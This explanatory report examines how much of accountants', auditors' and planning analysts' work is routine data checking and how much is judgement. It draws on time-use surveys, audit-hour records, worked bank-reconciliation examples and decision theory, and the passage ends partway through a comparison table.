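# Automating Professional Knowledge Work: Judgement and Routine Data Checking in Accounting and Similar Jobs

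## What do accountants do, and which parts are called routine?

Accounting is the work of recording what an organisation earns, spends, owns and owes, checking that the record is right, and reporting the result to managers, owners, lenders and tax authorities. The record is the general ledger, a master list of transactions sorted into accounts such as cash, sales, rent and wages. Businesses have used machines to help with the ledger for generations, and in the last few years they have begun to use generative AI, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to read invoices, sort transactions and draft entries.

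Accounting has become a standard test case for how far AI can take over skilled office work because so much of the job is handling records. People who know the profession often divide it into a dull part and a difficult part. Chloe Xie, who studies accounting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says in MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, "In accounting, there's laundry and there's poetry." The laundry is entering and processing data, and the poetry is forecasting, talking to clients and thinking about what the numbers mean. How well this division fits depends a good deal on the accountant.

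### The people who keep and check the books

Bookkeeping clerks enter transactions, assign each one to an account, and check figures and documents for mistakes. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, they held about 1.6 million jobs in 2024, at a median wage of $49,210, and typically had some college education but no degree. Auditing clerks may correct small errors, such as transcription mistakes, but typically report major discrepancies to an accountant or auditor. Employers had therefore already roughly separated routine work from judgement and assigned them to different people.

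Staff accountants work one level above clerks. They reconcile the harder accounts, make the entries that need some knowledge of accounting rules, and assemble the financial statements. Most have a degree, but the newest may do much the same work as clerks. The careers site Vault includes counting cash and verifying calculations among the usual first duties of a junior public accountant. The controller ranks above staff accountants, runs the accounting department, sets its policies and approves the monthly figures. US statistics class controllers as financial managers, whose median wage is $161,700, about twice the $81,680 given for accountants and auditors in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors*.

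Auditors examine accounts that somebody else prepared. An external auditor works for an outside firm and gives an opinion on whether the statements are free of material misstatement. Under the International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200*, an error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. Internal auditors do similar work for their own employer and also look for waste and fraud. Tax specialists compute what a person or company owes, prepare the returns and advise on the tax consequences of business decisions. Financial planning analysts build the budget, forecast the year and explain why spending has departed from the plan, relying on a ledger that other people keep.

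Official data group several of these jobs together. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, once had a separate code for accountants, but O*NET OnLine's page *Accountants* now redirects to a single code for accountants and auditors. That code's sample job titles include cost accountant, audit partner and revenue tax specialist. The tasks in O*NET OnLine's *How do they match* include tax returns, audit findings and comparisons of budgeted with actual costs. A statistic about "accountants" may therefore average together tax advisers and people who book supplier invoices, while leaving out the 1.6 million clerks, who have their own code.

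Public argument tends to attribute clerks' duties to accountants. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*, writes that accounting "often tops lists of the most automatable jobs" because it relies on data entry and reconciliation. The Bureau lists both duties for clerks and neither for accountants, although accountants do some of each. The evidence on AI also leans toward bookkeeping. The software studied in Choi and Xie's *Generative AI in Financial Reporting* mainly classifies transactions, records accruals and reconciles accounts. Murray noted that, as of mid-2025, tools of this sort had left audit, tax strategy and valuation largely untouched. Results from that software therefore should not be generalized to auditors.

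### A month-end close

Most businesses of any size draw up accounts every month. To do so, they first complete and check the ledger, a procedure called the month-end close, which can be slow. In the small and midsize firms that Choi and Xie studied, monthly statements were ready roughly two to three weeks after the month ended, according to MIT Sloan. Suppose a kitchen equipment wholesaler is closing its books for March.

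The accounts team begins by gathering documents: bank and card statements, supplier invoices, the payroll report, expense claims and delivery notes. A checklist covers most of this work and most of data validation, which means checking that records are complete, accurate and up to date before anybody uses them. Software can check whether invoice numbers run without gaps, whether any invoice appears twice, and whether the lines on each invoice add up to its total. But if a supplier has not sent its invoice by the third of April, somebody has to choose between waiting for it and closing the accounts without it.

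The next step is coding, which means assigning each transaction to an account. The phone bill goes to the telephone account every month. A mechanic's invoice for 2,300 for work on a forklift is harder to code. If the mechanic got the forklift running again, the cost is an expense for March. If the mechanic installed a new engine that will last for years, the company may need to record the cost as an asset and spread it over those years. The invoice may read only "forklift, parts and labour", in which case no rule applied to the document can settle the question, and someone has to find out from the warehouse what work was done.

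The team then reconciles the accounts, which means comparing two records of the same transactions and explaining every difference. They compare the ledger with the bank statement, the amount owed to a supplier with the supplier's own statement, and the stock on the books with the stock on the shelves. Software can match most lines by amount, date and reference. A person has to look into the exceptions, which are the lines that the software's rules cannot match or classify.

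The accountant then records accruals, which are entries for income or costs that belong to the period but have not yet been invoiced or paid. The wholesaler used electricity in March and will not get the bill until late April, so the accountant enters an estimate now and reverses it when the bill arrives. Some accruals need only arithmetic, such as a month's rent under a fixed lease. Others require judgement. If the company is in a dispute with a customer, the accountant must estimate the cost of legal work that the lawyers have not billed, and perhaps the chance of losing. The auditing standard from IFAC treats reasonable estimates of this kind as a matter of management's judgement.

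After the entries are recorded, someone reviews unusual changes. A simple rule can flag them, such as every account that has changed by more than 10 per cent and by more than 1,000 since February. The rule can flag a 40 per cent rise in freight costs when sales are flat, but it cannot determine whether the carrier raised its prices, a clerk recorded an invoice twice, or February's bill was recorded in March. It also misses accounts that should have changed but did not, which an experienced reviewer may notice.

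Finally, the controller approves the figures, the software produces the income statement and balance sheet, and the planning analysts compare the results with the budget. Producing the statements is mechanical once the ledger is right, but explaining to the managing director why profit fell takes judgement.

### One bank reconciliation

The wholesaler's bank statement for 31 March shows a balance of 51,050, while the cash account in its ledger shows 48,200. The two rarely agree on any given day because, as Penn State's *Bank Reconciliation* explains, some transactions reach the company's books before the bank's and others reach the bank's first. The accountant goes through both lists line by line, looking for the ledger entry that matches each cheque and deposit on the statement. AccountingCoach, a teaching site, describes this part of the job as a set of "tedious tasks".

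The search finds three kinds of difference. Suppliers have not yet cashed cheques worth 3,400, so the bank's figure is too high by that amount. A deposit of 500 made on the evening of the 31st is not yet on the statement. The bank also took a fee of 50 that nobody has entered in the ledger.

| | Bank statement | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Balance at 31 March | 51,050 | 48,200 |
| Uncashed cheques | −3,400 | |
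| Deposit in transit | +500 | |
| Bank fee | | −50 |
| Corrected balance | 48,150 | 48,150 |

Both sides come to 48,150. The cheques and the deposit are already in the ledger and should clear at the bank within days, so only the fee needs a new entry, which moves 50 from cash to bank charges.

Nearly all of this follows rules. A programmer could write down in full the steps for matching the lines, sorting the unmatched items by type, doing the sums and posting the fee. Somebody has to make decisions when an unmatched item is unusual. For example, one of the uncashed cheques may be seven months old, and somebody must find out whether the supplier lost it, disputes the invoice or has gone out of business.

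The deposit is a better example, because the table would look the same if an employee had pocketed the 500. The ledger would show the money, the bank statement would not, and the line "deposit in transit" would still make the totals match. The accountant has to be suspicious enough to check that the money arrives in April.

The worked example from Penn State has other differences that occur in practice: a cheque for 2,000 that the company had entered as 1,760, a cheque for 320 that the bank had charged to the wrong customer, and a customer's cheque for 2,200 that came back unpaid. Recording the unpaid cheque is mechanical, since the customer owes the money again, but the accountant has to estimate whether the customer will ever pay.

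### What "routine" and "judgement" mean

Economists who study automation break jobs into tasks. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and distinguishes it from a skill, which is a capability of the worker. An occupation is then a bundle of tasks that one worker performs.

The usual definition of a routine task comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which defines a task as routine if a machine could do it by "following explicit programmed rules". Its examples of routine mental work are record-keeping and calculation, and it notes that computers had been taking over the calculating work of bookkeepers and other workers for three decades. It classes "responding to discrepancies" as problem-solving, which computers make more valuable.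 By this definition, the matching in the bank reconciliation above is routine, while dealing with the seven-month-old cheque is problem-solving.

Autor and colleagues' 2003 definition of a routine task, one whose rules can be written out, is narrower than the everyday sense of the word. In the survey data of O*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, 68 per cent of respondents called repeating the same tasks extremely important to the job, and the question's example is checking entries in a ledger. The question measures repetition, but a task can be repetitive and dull without anybody being able to write out its rules. Autor and colleagues gave the example of reading scrawled handwriting on a personal cheque, which most adults find easy but which was not routine by their definition. Modern AI learns such tasks from examples, without a programmer spelling out the steps,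 so machines can now do some tasks that are not routine in this sense.

IFAC defines professional judgement as "the application of relevant training, knowledge and experience" in making informed decisions about what to do in the circumstances of a particular audit, within the limits of auditing, accounting and ethical standards. The UK regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (2022), uses the same wording. Auditors need judgement above all in deciding what is material, which procedures to carry out, whether they have enough evidence, and whether management's estimates are reasonable. The definition covers only auditors, but the idea carries over to the rest of accounting, where judgement also means deciding what to do when the rules and the data do not settle the answer.

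The exact line between routine work and judgement is open to dispute. IFAC observes that most of an auditor's work in forming an opinion consists of "obtaining and evaluating audit evidence". Obtaining evidence is close to clerical work, but evaluating it clearly is not.

### One claim, two conclusions

A common claim is that accountants spend most of their time collecting and checking records and only a minority of it exercising judgement. Xie, who is not sceptical about the profession, told Murray that much of what accountants do is "deeply routine", but that a "non-trivial proportion" depends on context and requires a lot of judgement. People who accept this description draw opposite conclusions from it.

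One conclusion is that accounting is nearly automatable. If accountants spend most of their hours checking data, and software can do that checking, a firm will need far fewer people to supply the judgement that remains. This reasoning is why accounting appears on lists of jobs vulnerable to automation.

Another prediction is that accountants will hand over their routine work and spend all their time on judgement. Stalick (2026) argues in *How early-career accountants and their employers can thrive in the AI era* that AI does not reduce the need for people who understand the numbers and in many ways "raises the bar". Choi and Xie take a similar view in remarks quoted by CFO Dive, saying that AI augments human judgement and that accountants remain vital for supervising the AI and handling novel or complex cases.

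Both conclusions assume that checking can be separated from judgement. They differ on what happens to the hours that automation frees. An employer can keep the same staff and give them more advisory work, if clients will pay for it, or have fewer people do the existing judgement work. The share of work that is routine does not determine which happens, although people often argue as if it did.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a loss of 94,300 clerk jobs between 2024 and 2034, because fewer employees can now do the same amount of work. It expects the remaining clerks' work to become more analytical. For accountants and auditors, it expects automation to make advisory duties more prominent without reducing overall demand, and it projects a gain of 72,800 jobs over the same period. These projections date from August 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

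## How much of the working week goes on collecting and checking data?

It should be possible to check the claim that accountants spend most of their time on records and little on judgement against data on their working hours. Surveys cover financial planning analysts best. Audit firms record their employees' hours by rank, which gives a rougher but less subjective measure for auditors. The evidence is thinnest for the people the claim is usually about, the staff accountants and bookkeepers who do most of the work of matching records and chasing missing information in a month-end close.

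### What planning teams report

FP&A Trends, a research and events group for financial planning and analysis (FP&A), has surveyed finance professionals since 2017. In the group's *From Ambition to Execution* (2025), 459 respondents estimated that their teams spent 46 per cent of their time collecting and validating data, 23 per cent producing and formatting reports, and 31 per cent on what the group calls high-value work, which means finding out what is driving the results and helping managers act on it. A year later, 475 respondents put data collection and validation at 47 per cent and high-value work at 32 per cent, the group's head of research said in a webinar published as OneStream's *2026 FP&A trends* (2026).

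An older survey found a less favourable division of analysts' time. The Association for Financial Professionals, a professional society, ran it with the benchmarking organisation APQC between November 2018 and March 2019. *Preparing for the Next Level of Financial Planning and Analysis* (Vlachos, Collins and colleagues, 2019) reports that the 437 respondents spent 75 per cent of their time gathering data and administering the planning process, and 25 per cent on analysis. The share spent on analysis was two percentage points higher than APQC had found in 2010. A blog post by the planning-software company Vena, *FP&A Professionals Only Spend 25% of Their Time on Analysis*, divides the 75 per cent into 42 per cent gathering data and 33 per cent administering the process.

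The table's 2019 row comes from a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals and APQC, and the other rows come from the FP&A Trends survey. The middle figure for 2026 is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

| Year | Respondents | Collecting and checking data | Producing reports or running the process | Analysis and advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 437 | 42% | 33% | 25% |
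| 2021 | 342 | 43% | 22% | 35% |
| 2025 | 459 | 46% | 23% | 31% |
| 2026 | 475 | 47% | 21% | 32% |

In every row, collecting and checking data takes up less than half of the week. The total reaches "most of their time" only if the middle column is added, and it is not obvious that it should be. Administering a planning process can mean setting deadlines and chasing departments for their numbers, which is tedious but is not data checking. The process can also involve a lot of people. One technology company told Vlachos and colleagues that its forecast had once occupied 600 to 700 people for three weeks.

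Producing reports is even harder to classify, and FP&A Trends has changed its own classification. FP&A Trends (2021) described producing reports as turning raw data into analyses for end users, and counted it as high-value work. By 2025 the group described it as formatting and basic information generation, and left it out of the high-value total. Applying the 2021 classification to the 2025 answers raises the share of time planning teams spent on high-value work from 31 to 54 per cent.

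Respondents to the 2021 edition classed only 22 per cent of their teams' time as high value and said that the share ought to be 55 per cent. The high-value share in this one survey of 342 people is therefore 22 per cent by the respondents' own classification, 35 per cent if it covers insight and action, or 57 per cent if it also covers reports.

### Who gives these answers, and how

Nobody in either survey kept a diary of their working time. The FP&A Trends (2026) questionnaire takes about ten minutes, and a single respondent estimates how the whole team divides its total time, with answers that must add up to 100. An analyst who notices a duplicate carrier invoice while writing a comment on freight costs is analysing and validating at once, but the respondent has to count that time as one or the other.

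The respondents are mostly not the people who do the work. In 2025, 67 per cent were directors, vice-presidents or top executives, and 5 per cent were analysts or accountants. The 2019 survey had more analysts and specialists, at 16 per cent, but 62 per cent were senior managers, directors or above. In 2025, 43 per cent of respondents' companies had a turnover above $1 billion. A finance director in a company that size may have a decent sense of what holds the team up each month without knowing how many hours each person spends on it. It isn't clear whether this makes the figures too high or too low. Directors may overestimate the data work because they notice it when a report is late, or underestimate it because they no longer do it.

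SAP paid for the 2021 edition and OneStream for the next two discussed here, and both sell planning software. That is a reason to treat the numbers with care, but not to discard them. FP&A Trends describes its researchers as independent, and in 2025 it published a result that does little to promote its sponsor's kind of product. Teams on modern cloud planning platforms spent only five percentage points more of their time on high-value work than other teams did, which the group called a slight improvement. The sponsors' commercial interest probably affects the choice of questions and the labels given to the answers more than the numbers themselves.

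FP&A Trends defined low-value activities in 2021 as those that "could be automated and do not require specialist skills", and included data collection and data validation among them. Its finding that teams spend nearly half their time on low-value work is therefore not evidence that nearly half the work can be automated, because the group assumed this before it surveyed anyone. Respondents had no way to report that some of their validation took skill. Checking that an invoice adds up takes none, but noticing that the regional sales file leaves out a business the company bought in May takes someone who knows about the purchase.

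In the 2026 webinar, the head of research said the 47 per cent covered time spent on both collecting and validating data, but the written takeaways on OneStream's page attribute all of it to collection. Validation is more likely than collection to involve judgement, so the written version makes the work sound more mechanical than the respondents reported.

Surveys that ask about a narrower category of valuable work get smaller shares. Adaptive Insights, another seller of planning software, asked chief financial officers at the end of 2016 how much time their teams spent on "strategic tasks", and they said 17 per cent, according to *Actionable insights are limited by reporting process inefficiencies* (Alsop, 2017). This need not conflict with the 25 per cent for "value-added analysis" that Vlachos and colleagues reported two years later, because much useful analysis isn't strategic.

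### How stable the figures are

A one-point change between 2025 and 2026 means nothing, since different people answered. Larger jumps in the series are also doubtful. FP&A Trends reported that the time teams spent driving actions rose from 5 per cent in 2020 to 16 per cent in 2021, and attributed this to the pandemic forcing companies to act fast. That may be part of the reason, but it would be remarkable if planning teams around the world had tripled the share of time they gave to one activity within a year. A change in who answered, or in how they understood the category, seems at least as likely. The group's summary of the trend does not quite match its data either. According to the 2025 edition, the share of time spent on high-value work has never exceeded one-third since 2019, but the same edition gives 35 per cent for 2024, equal to the figure for 2021.

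Over a longer period, though, the share of time has changed little. FP&A Trends put collection and validation at 54 per cent in 2019, 47 per cent in 2020 and 43 per cent in 2021, but the figure was back at 47 per cent by 2026. The APQC figures moved by two points in nine years. Planning software improved over the same period, and by 2026 about a fifth of teams were using generative AI. The tools may have saved time that teams then spent on more data, the volume of which FP&A Trends says has exploded. It is also possible that busy directors, when asked for a rough split, give much the same answer every year. We can't tell from estimates of this kind which explanation is right.

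In the 2025 survey, the way teams divided their time varied widely with the quality of their company's data. Teams that rated their data as best-in-class or advanced spent 35 per cent of their time collecting and validating it, and 42 per cent on insight and action. Teams with poor data spent 59 per cent and 19 per cent. Every group spent 22 or 23 per cent of its time producing reports, so teams that spent less time on collecting and checking seem to have used the difference for analysis. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the burden of data work depends as much on the employer's systems as on the occupation.

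The same person supplied both ratings. A director who is fed up with the data will probably mark its quality down and the hours up, and that alone would produce some of the pattern. The gap also varies from year to year. In the 2026 webinar, the figures for insight and action were 53 per cent with high-quality data and 13 per cent with low-quality data, a gap of 40 points, whereas the widest gap in 2025 was 23 points. Even the teams with the best data in 2025 reported spending an average of more than a third of their time collecting and checking it, while FP&A Trends recommends less than 30 per cent.

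Comparisons between AI users and everyone else rest on smaller numbers. FP&A Trends reported in 2025 that teams using generative AI for advanced forecasting spent 46 per cent of their time on insight and action, 15 percentage points above the average. But only 18 per cent of the 459 organisations used generative AI, and about a tenth of those, roughly eight teams, were trying it on forecasting or scenarios. The 2026 edition has more users. In *The Readiness Gap*, a summary of that edition for OneStream, Chatterjee (2026) repeats the warning that the link between AI use and better results does not prove that AI caused them, and suggests that AI does best in teams whose data and planning were already in order.

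### Auditors' hours by rank

Audit firms log the hours each person works on each client. These logs are better evidence than recall, and researchers have occasionally obtained them. Bell, Knechel and Willingham (1994), in *An Exploratory Analysis of the Determinants of Audit Engagement Resource Allocations*, used records of 249 audits by one large international firm from 1986 to 1989. They sorted the clients into ten equal groups by assets and calculated how the hours were divided among four ranks: staff, who are the newest auditors; seniors, the next rank up; managers, who supervise the engagement; and partners, who take responsibility for the opinion.

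| | Smallest tenth of clients | Fifth tenth | Largest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average assets | $1.3 million | $10.2 million | $1.0 billion |
| Average audit hours | 257 | 527 | 5,700 |
| Partners | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| Managers | 18% | 13% | 12% |
| Seniors | 43% | 40% | 28% |
| Staff | 32% | 43% | 55% |

The hours in this table can't show on their own how routine auditing is, because the answer depends on whether seniors' work counts as judgement. If only the ranks above senior exercise judgement, it takes 25 per cent of the hours on the smallest audits and 17 per cent on the largest, and most of auditing is routine. If seniors' work counts too, the shares rise to 68 and 45 per cent.

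A senior auditor's work depends on the size of the audit. Bell and colleagues, drawing on conversations with auditors, explain that on small audits most of a senior's work is procedural and consists of testing individual transactions and balances and documenting the tests. A small audit doesn't justify having junior staff and a supervisor, so the senior does the testing. As clients grow, the firm brings in cheaper staff to do the testing and the senior shifts to supervising them.

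The rise in the staff's share from 32 to 55 per cent may only mean that firms can delegate more of the work on an audit of 5,700 hours, so it does not show that large audits contain more routine work. If "most" of a senior's time on a small audit means at least half, and everything staff did counts as procedural, then procedural work took up at least about 54 per cent of the hours on small audits. That is about the same as the staff's share on the largest audits, where juniors do the testing.

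Rank is also a misleading guide to judgement among the most junior and most senior staff. A first-year auditor who tests deposits and finds that one never reached the bank has done something that matters to the audit opinion. Partners spend some of their hours getting to know the client. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, found that lead partners work noticeably more hours in their first year with a client and fewer in the fourth and fifth, before the rules require them to hand over. The extra first-year hours do not necessarily involve more judgement, and much of that time is probably spent reading.

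The data from Bell and colleagues are also nearly forty years old and come from a single firm. Gipper and colleagues used newer and much broader records, collected by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of US listed companies. Their sample covers 17,903 yearly audits of 3,333 clients by six large firms between 2008 and 2014. The median lead partner spent 293 hours on a client in a year, or 4.5 per cent of the audit's total hours. The review partner, a second partner who goes over the work, spent a median of 51 hours.

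These shares are close to the 5 per cent that Bell and colleagues found for partners on large audits two decades earlier. A rough cross-check gives a similar figure. Gipper and colleagues report that the average lead partner oversees more than 23,000 staff hours a year and spends about 60 per cent of working time on billable client work. In a 2,000-hour year that is 1,200 partner hours, or about one for every nineteen staff hours, which is about 5 per cent of the total. The partner's share of audit hours seems to have changed little, although nearly everything about the accounting systems under audit has changed.

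Managers' hours vary more, judging by figures from one regulator, Malaysia's Audit Oversight Board. Its *Inspection Report 2018* shows that partners and managers together accounted for 11 to 37 per cent of total hours in audits that the board inspected in 2017 and 2018 and found satisfactory. The board regards their involvement as a key factor in audit quality. But audits passed inspection at both ends of that range, so there is no standard mix of senior and junior hours from which to work out how much judgement an audit needs.

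Bell and colleagues noted in a footnote that, according to auditors, large clients with reliable electronic systems were growing unwilling to pay for junior staff to test routine transactions in which errors seldom turned up. So clients were already putting pressure on the hours at the bottom of the table more than thirty years ago.

### The accountants who keep the books

For accountants outside planning and audit, the numbers in circulation come mainly from companies that want to sell them something. Dext, which makes software for the paperwork that comes before bookkeeping, surveyed 300 accountants in the UK. Bdaily's *Admin agony* (2023) reported the result under the headline that 39 per cent of them spend over half their day on manual tasks. This is weaker support for the common claim than it sounds, because it implies that about six in ten did not say this, so the typical accountant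 in the survey spends half the day or less on manual tasks. "Manual" is also a loose word, covering typing in receipts and presumably some work that a machine could not do.

Articles about AI and accounting often cite a figure of 60 per cent. McCain, in *How AI Is Eating Accounting's Most Expensive Time Sink*, writes that the average certified public accountant (CPA) spends 60 per cent of working hours on compliance work, and that this has been true for decades. McCain counts data entry, document handling, reconciliation and follow-up emails as compliance work. AgentPill's *AI Tools for Accountants and Bookkeepers* (2026) gives 60 per cent as the share of the week spent on tasks that don't require a CPA licence.

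These are two different quantities. Preparing a difficult tax return is ordinarily considered compliance work and may well need a qualified person, while scheduling a client meeting is not compliance work and needs no licence. Neither article cites a survey where it gives the number. Both recommend automation, which McCain installs for accounting firms, and AgentPill's post carries affiliate links. The 60 per cent figure is best left out of any calculation until someone produces a survey sample and question to support it.

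Official statistics are of limited help. O*NET rates how important repetition is in clerks' work, and that rating can't be converted into hours. The firmest number for ledger accountants is a by-product of research on AI. According to the Journal of Accountancy, Choi and Xie found that accountants using generative AI moved about 8.5 per cent of their time out of routine data entry. Routine entry had therefore been taking up at least that much of their time, though this is a low minimum.

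### A range that the evidence supports

A fair estimate is that corporate planning teams spend between 40 and 55 per cent of the working week collecting and checking data. The bottom of the range comes from the 42 and 43 per cent in the 2019 and 2021 surveys, and the top from the 54 per cent that FP&A Trends reported for 2019. Analysis and advice take roughly 25 to 35 per cent. The remainder, between a fifth and a third, goes on producing reports and running the process, and figures of 70 or 75 per cent for routine work include it. Some teams will fall outside the 40 to 55 per cent range, since teams with the best data averaged 35 per cent and those with the worst averaged 59 per cent.

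The range comes from directors and finance chiefs describing their own teams, mostly in Europe and North America and often in large companies. It measures time spent collecting and checking data, and doesn't show how much of that work software could do. There is no equivalent range for auditing. In the one firm with a full breakdown, partners and managers did between 17 and 25 per cent of the hours. Procedural testing probably took more than half, but that estimate relies on what auditors told the researchers about seniors. Bookkeeping clerks presumably spend a larger share of their time collecting and checking data than planning analysts do, given what their job consists of. These surveys give no basis for estimating the share for tax specialists.

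## Can judgement be separated from checking?

Neither surveys of working time nor audit firms' logs measure how much judgement people use during the hours they spend on data. Before software can take over the checking and leave the judgement to people, someone has to tell the two apart, preferably in advance. Management theory, auditing research, economics and philosophy each offer a way to do this, but they classify some ordinary accounting tasks differently.

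### Four ways to draw the line

In 1960 Herbert Simon, an economist who helped to found artificial intelligence, divided decisions into programmed and non-programmed ones. Management textbooks still teach the division. O'Reilly's *How Does a Manager Make Programmed Decisions?* defines a decision as programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and somebody has worked out a specific way of handling it. It gives the example of a garage where a mechanic has damaged a customer's wheel rim. The manager doesn't need to think hard, because the company probably has a standard answer, such as replacing the rim at its own expense. Programmed decisions don't require a computer. LibreTexts' *Programmed and Nonprogrammed Decisions* describes them as fairly easy to teach to someone else, and describes non-programmed decisions as new and lacking well-defined criteria.

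Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, argued that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is "vague, fluid" and depends on how powerful the solver is. People expect a well-structured problem to have a definite test for any proposed answer and a mechanical way to apply the test. They also expect that the solver can list in advance all the states and moves that might matter, and that the work needs only a practical amount of computation. Simon argued that even chess falls short, since no player can calculate the best move and everyone has to settle for an estimate. Problems generally arrive ill structured and become well structured when someone prepares them. In bank reconciliation, for example, software can match the lines because the bank and the company have already reduced their dealings to dated lists of amounts, which took other people a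 good deal of work.

Auditing researchers turned Simon's division into three grades of task. They proposed automation for structured tasks, decision support software for semi-structured ones, and for unstructured ones expert systems, which were programs that stored specialists' knowledge. *A Model of the Effects of Audit Task Complexity* (Bonner, 1994) traces the difficulty of a task to the amount and clarity of information in its input, processing and output. Bonner argues that audit tasks vary little in output because auditors generally have a definite goal and standards for judging the result. The input is often much less clear, so the auditor has to decide which facts count as evidence and what value to put on them. Bonner cites suggestions that experts have their greatest advantage at this stage. If so, a good deal of expertise goes into collecting data, which the planning surveys classify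 as low-value work.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, instead separate judgement from prediction. Prediction means using known information to generate new information, which includes sorting things into categories as well as forecasting. Judgement means working out what each possible action would be worth in each possible state of the world. When a bank decides whether to approve a card payment, for example, software can estimate the chance of fraud, but the bank also needs to know how much it loses by turning away an honest customer and how much by paying a thief. In their model, a perfect prediction has no value by itself, because someone who knows exactly which state has arisen, but not what the risky action would be worth in that state, does best to stick with the safe default.

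The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1960s that people know more than they can tell. For example, they can recognise a face without being able to say how. On this view, judgement is the part of a skill that its owner cannot put into words, as when a senior auditor senses something odd about a batch of invoices before working out what it is. Agrawal and colleagues also discuss recognising faces, but as a task that machine learning can now do by prediction.

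### How auditors classified their own tasks

If a task is routine, a beginner with good instructions should do it about as well as a veteran. In 1987 Abdolmohammadi and Wright reported experiments on structured, semi-structured and unstructured audit tasks. A separate panel of 88 partners and managers set the staff level each task required. The researchers classed people at or above that level as experienced, and auditors below it and auditing students as inexperienced. The two groups' decisions differed significantly on each task. When the researchers pooled all their subjects, they found only an isolated effect of experience. The effect of experience seems to depend on what a task demands, and averaging over many tasks can hide it.

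Abdolmohammadi and Wright stated that the experienced and inexperienced groups differed on each task. According to a later summary in the auditing literature, however, experience changed decisions on unstructured and some semi-structured tasks, but not on structured ones. The summary supports a clean line between routine work and judgement, but it is hard to reconcile with the original statement. A gradient, in which experience matters more as tasks become less structured, is probably the safer reading. In *An Examination of the Effects of Experience and Task Complexity*, Sayrani, Khajavi and Noshadi ran similar experiments in Iran and concluded that inexperienced auditors are unreliable stand-ins for experienced ones, particularly on unstructured tasks, which also fits a gradient.

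Researchers also asked auditors which tasks a machine could help with. In *Factors affecting auditors' perceptions of applicable decision aids for various audit tasks* (Abdolmohammadi, 1991), 49 partners and managers chose automation, decision support, an expert system or strictly human processing for each task on a comprehensive list. An inventory published in 1999 listed 332 audit tasks, with managers' and partners' ratings of how structured each was, the lowest rank that could perform it and the decision aid that suited it. Both treat judgement as a property of small audit tasks, and an auditor would do many of these in a day.

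A 1996 study of audit risk assessment, in which auditors work out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong, only partly supported the three-grade scheme. In the study, 134 auditors from seven international firms said which type of decision aid was appropriate for each of 30 risk-assessment tasks. For 22 of the tasks, at least half of the auditors said that only people should do them, however structured the tasks were. The choice of aid followed the degree of structure, as the scheme predicted, only for the other eight, which counted as programmable. Neither the auditors' rank nor their speciality, including computer auditing, changed the overall conclusion.

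A clear procedure was evidently not enough to make auditors willing to hand a task over. But the figure of 22 in 30 doesn't estimate how much of auditing is judgement, because risk assessment is among the parts that depend on judgement most. The auditors were also thinking of 1990s software, and they had some interest in the answer. The lasting finding is that "structured" and "programmable" are different properties, and people who use "routine" for both are likely to misunderstand each other.

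### Four hard cases

Suppose the kitchen equipment wholesaler receives an invoice for 18,000 for work on its warehouse roof after a storm. Like the forklift invoice in March, it is an expense if the work was a repair and an asset if it was an improvement. The roofer replaced a third of the sheeting with a better material than the original. The accountant could classify the forklift invoice after a call to the warehouse, because only a fact was missing. For the roof, the accountant has all the facts and still has to decide whether replacing a third of it in better material is a repair.

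The company could write a rule that any job replacing more than a quarter of a roof is an improvement. The decision would then be programmed in Simon's sense, although someone would have had to choose the threshold. Without the rule, most accountants would call the decision judgement. Agrawal and colleagues would still treat it largely as prediction, because a system that had seen enough roofing invoices and their eventual treatment could estimate which category a job belongs to.

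Suppose a bank reconciliation is out by 90. Swapping two digits, such as entering 540 as 450, always produces a difference divisible by nine, so 90 looks like a typing error, but it could also be theft. Tracing it would take half an hour and cost the company about 20. Say the chance of theft is one in a hundred. If the same employee handles the cash and keeps the ledger, a theft could go on for months and reach 5,000, so the expected loss from ignoring the difference is 50 and it is worth tracing. If the company splits those duties and is unlikely to lose more than 500, the expected loss is about 5 and tracing it isn't worthwhile. The predicted chance of theft is the same in both companies, but the right decision differs because the possible loss does.

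This fits Agrawal and colleagues' definition of judgement well, but it also shows a weakness in it. The likely size of a theft is a fact about the world, which software could also estimate from enough past cases. The judgement that remains is how much the company minds losing the money compared with, for instance, treating an honest clerk as a suspect. Many companies avoid the question by writing off any difference under a set limit. That makes the decision programmed, but it also lets a dishonest clerk who knows the limit take just under that amount each month.

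Of the four cases, choosing materiality is the closest to pure judgement about what outcomes are worth. Auditors often start from a rule of thumb such as 5 per cent of profit before tax. If the wholesaler made 400,000, the threshold is 20,000. But profit may have been unusually low this year, and an auditor could reasonably start from sales instead. Half a per cent of sales of 12 million is 60,000, so an error of 35,000 would be material only if the auditor started from profit. A much smaller error could also matter if it turned a loss into a profit or kept the company within the terms of a bank loan. The arithmetic takes seconds, but choosing the base means thinking about who will read the accounts and how an error could change their decisions.

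Deciding when to stop looking for evidence is harder to classify as judgement or checking, because it isn't really a separate task. Each of an auditor's tests may be well structured, but there is no definite criterion for whether the tests together provide enough evidence, and every surprising result changes what the next test should be. Simon made the same observation about chess, which can seem well structured when a player considers a single move but not over a whole game.

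Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, model a related problem in which a person's judgement in each situation gets worse as they watch more situations. In this model, it is best to watch only the situations where judgement matters most and let the machine's prediction settle the rest, even though the person would have decided some of them better. An audit manager who reads only the files marked high-risk already does this.

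The table applies the four definitions to the hard cases that can be treated as single tasks, and to two simpler cases. An auditor could dispute how the definitions are applied in several entries.

| Task | Has someone worked out a procedure? | How structured is it? | Prediction, or judgement of what outcomes are worth? | Can the worker state the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching bank lines | Yes | Structured | Prediction | Yes |
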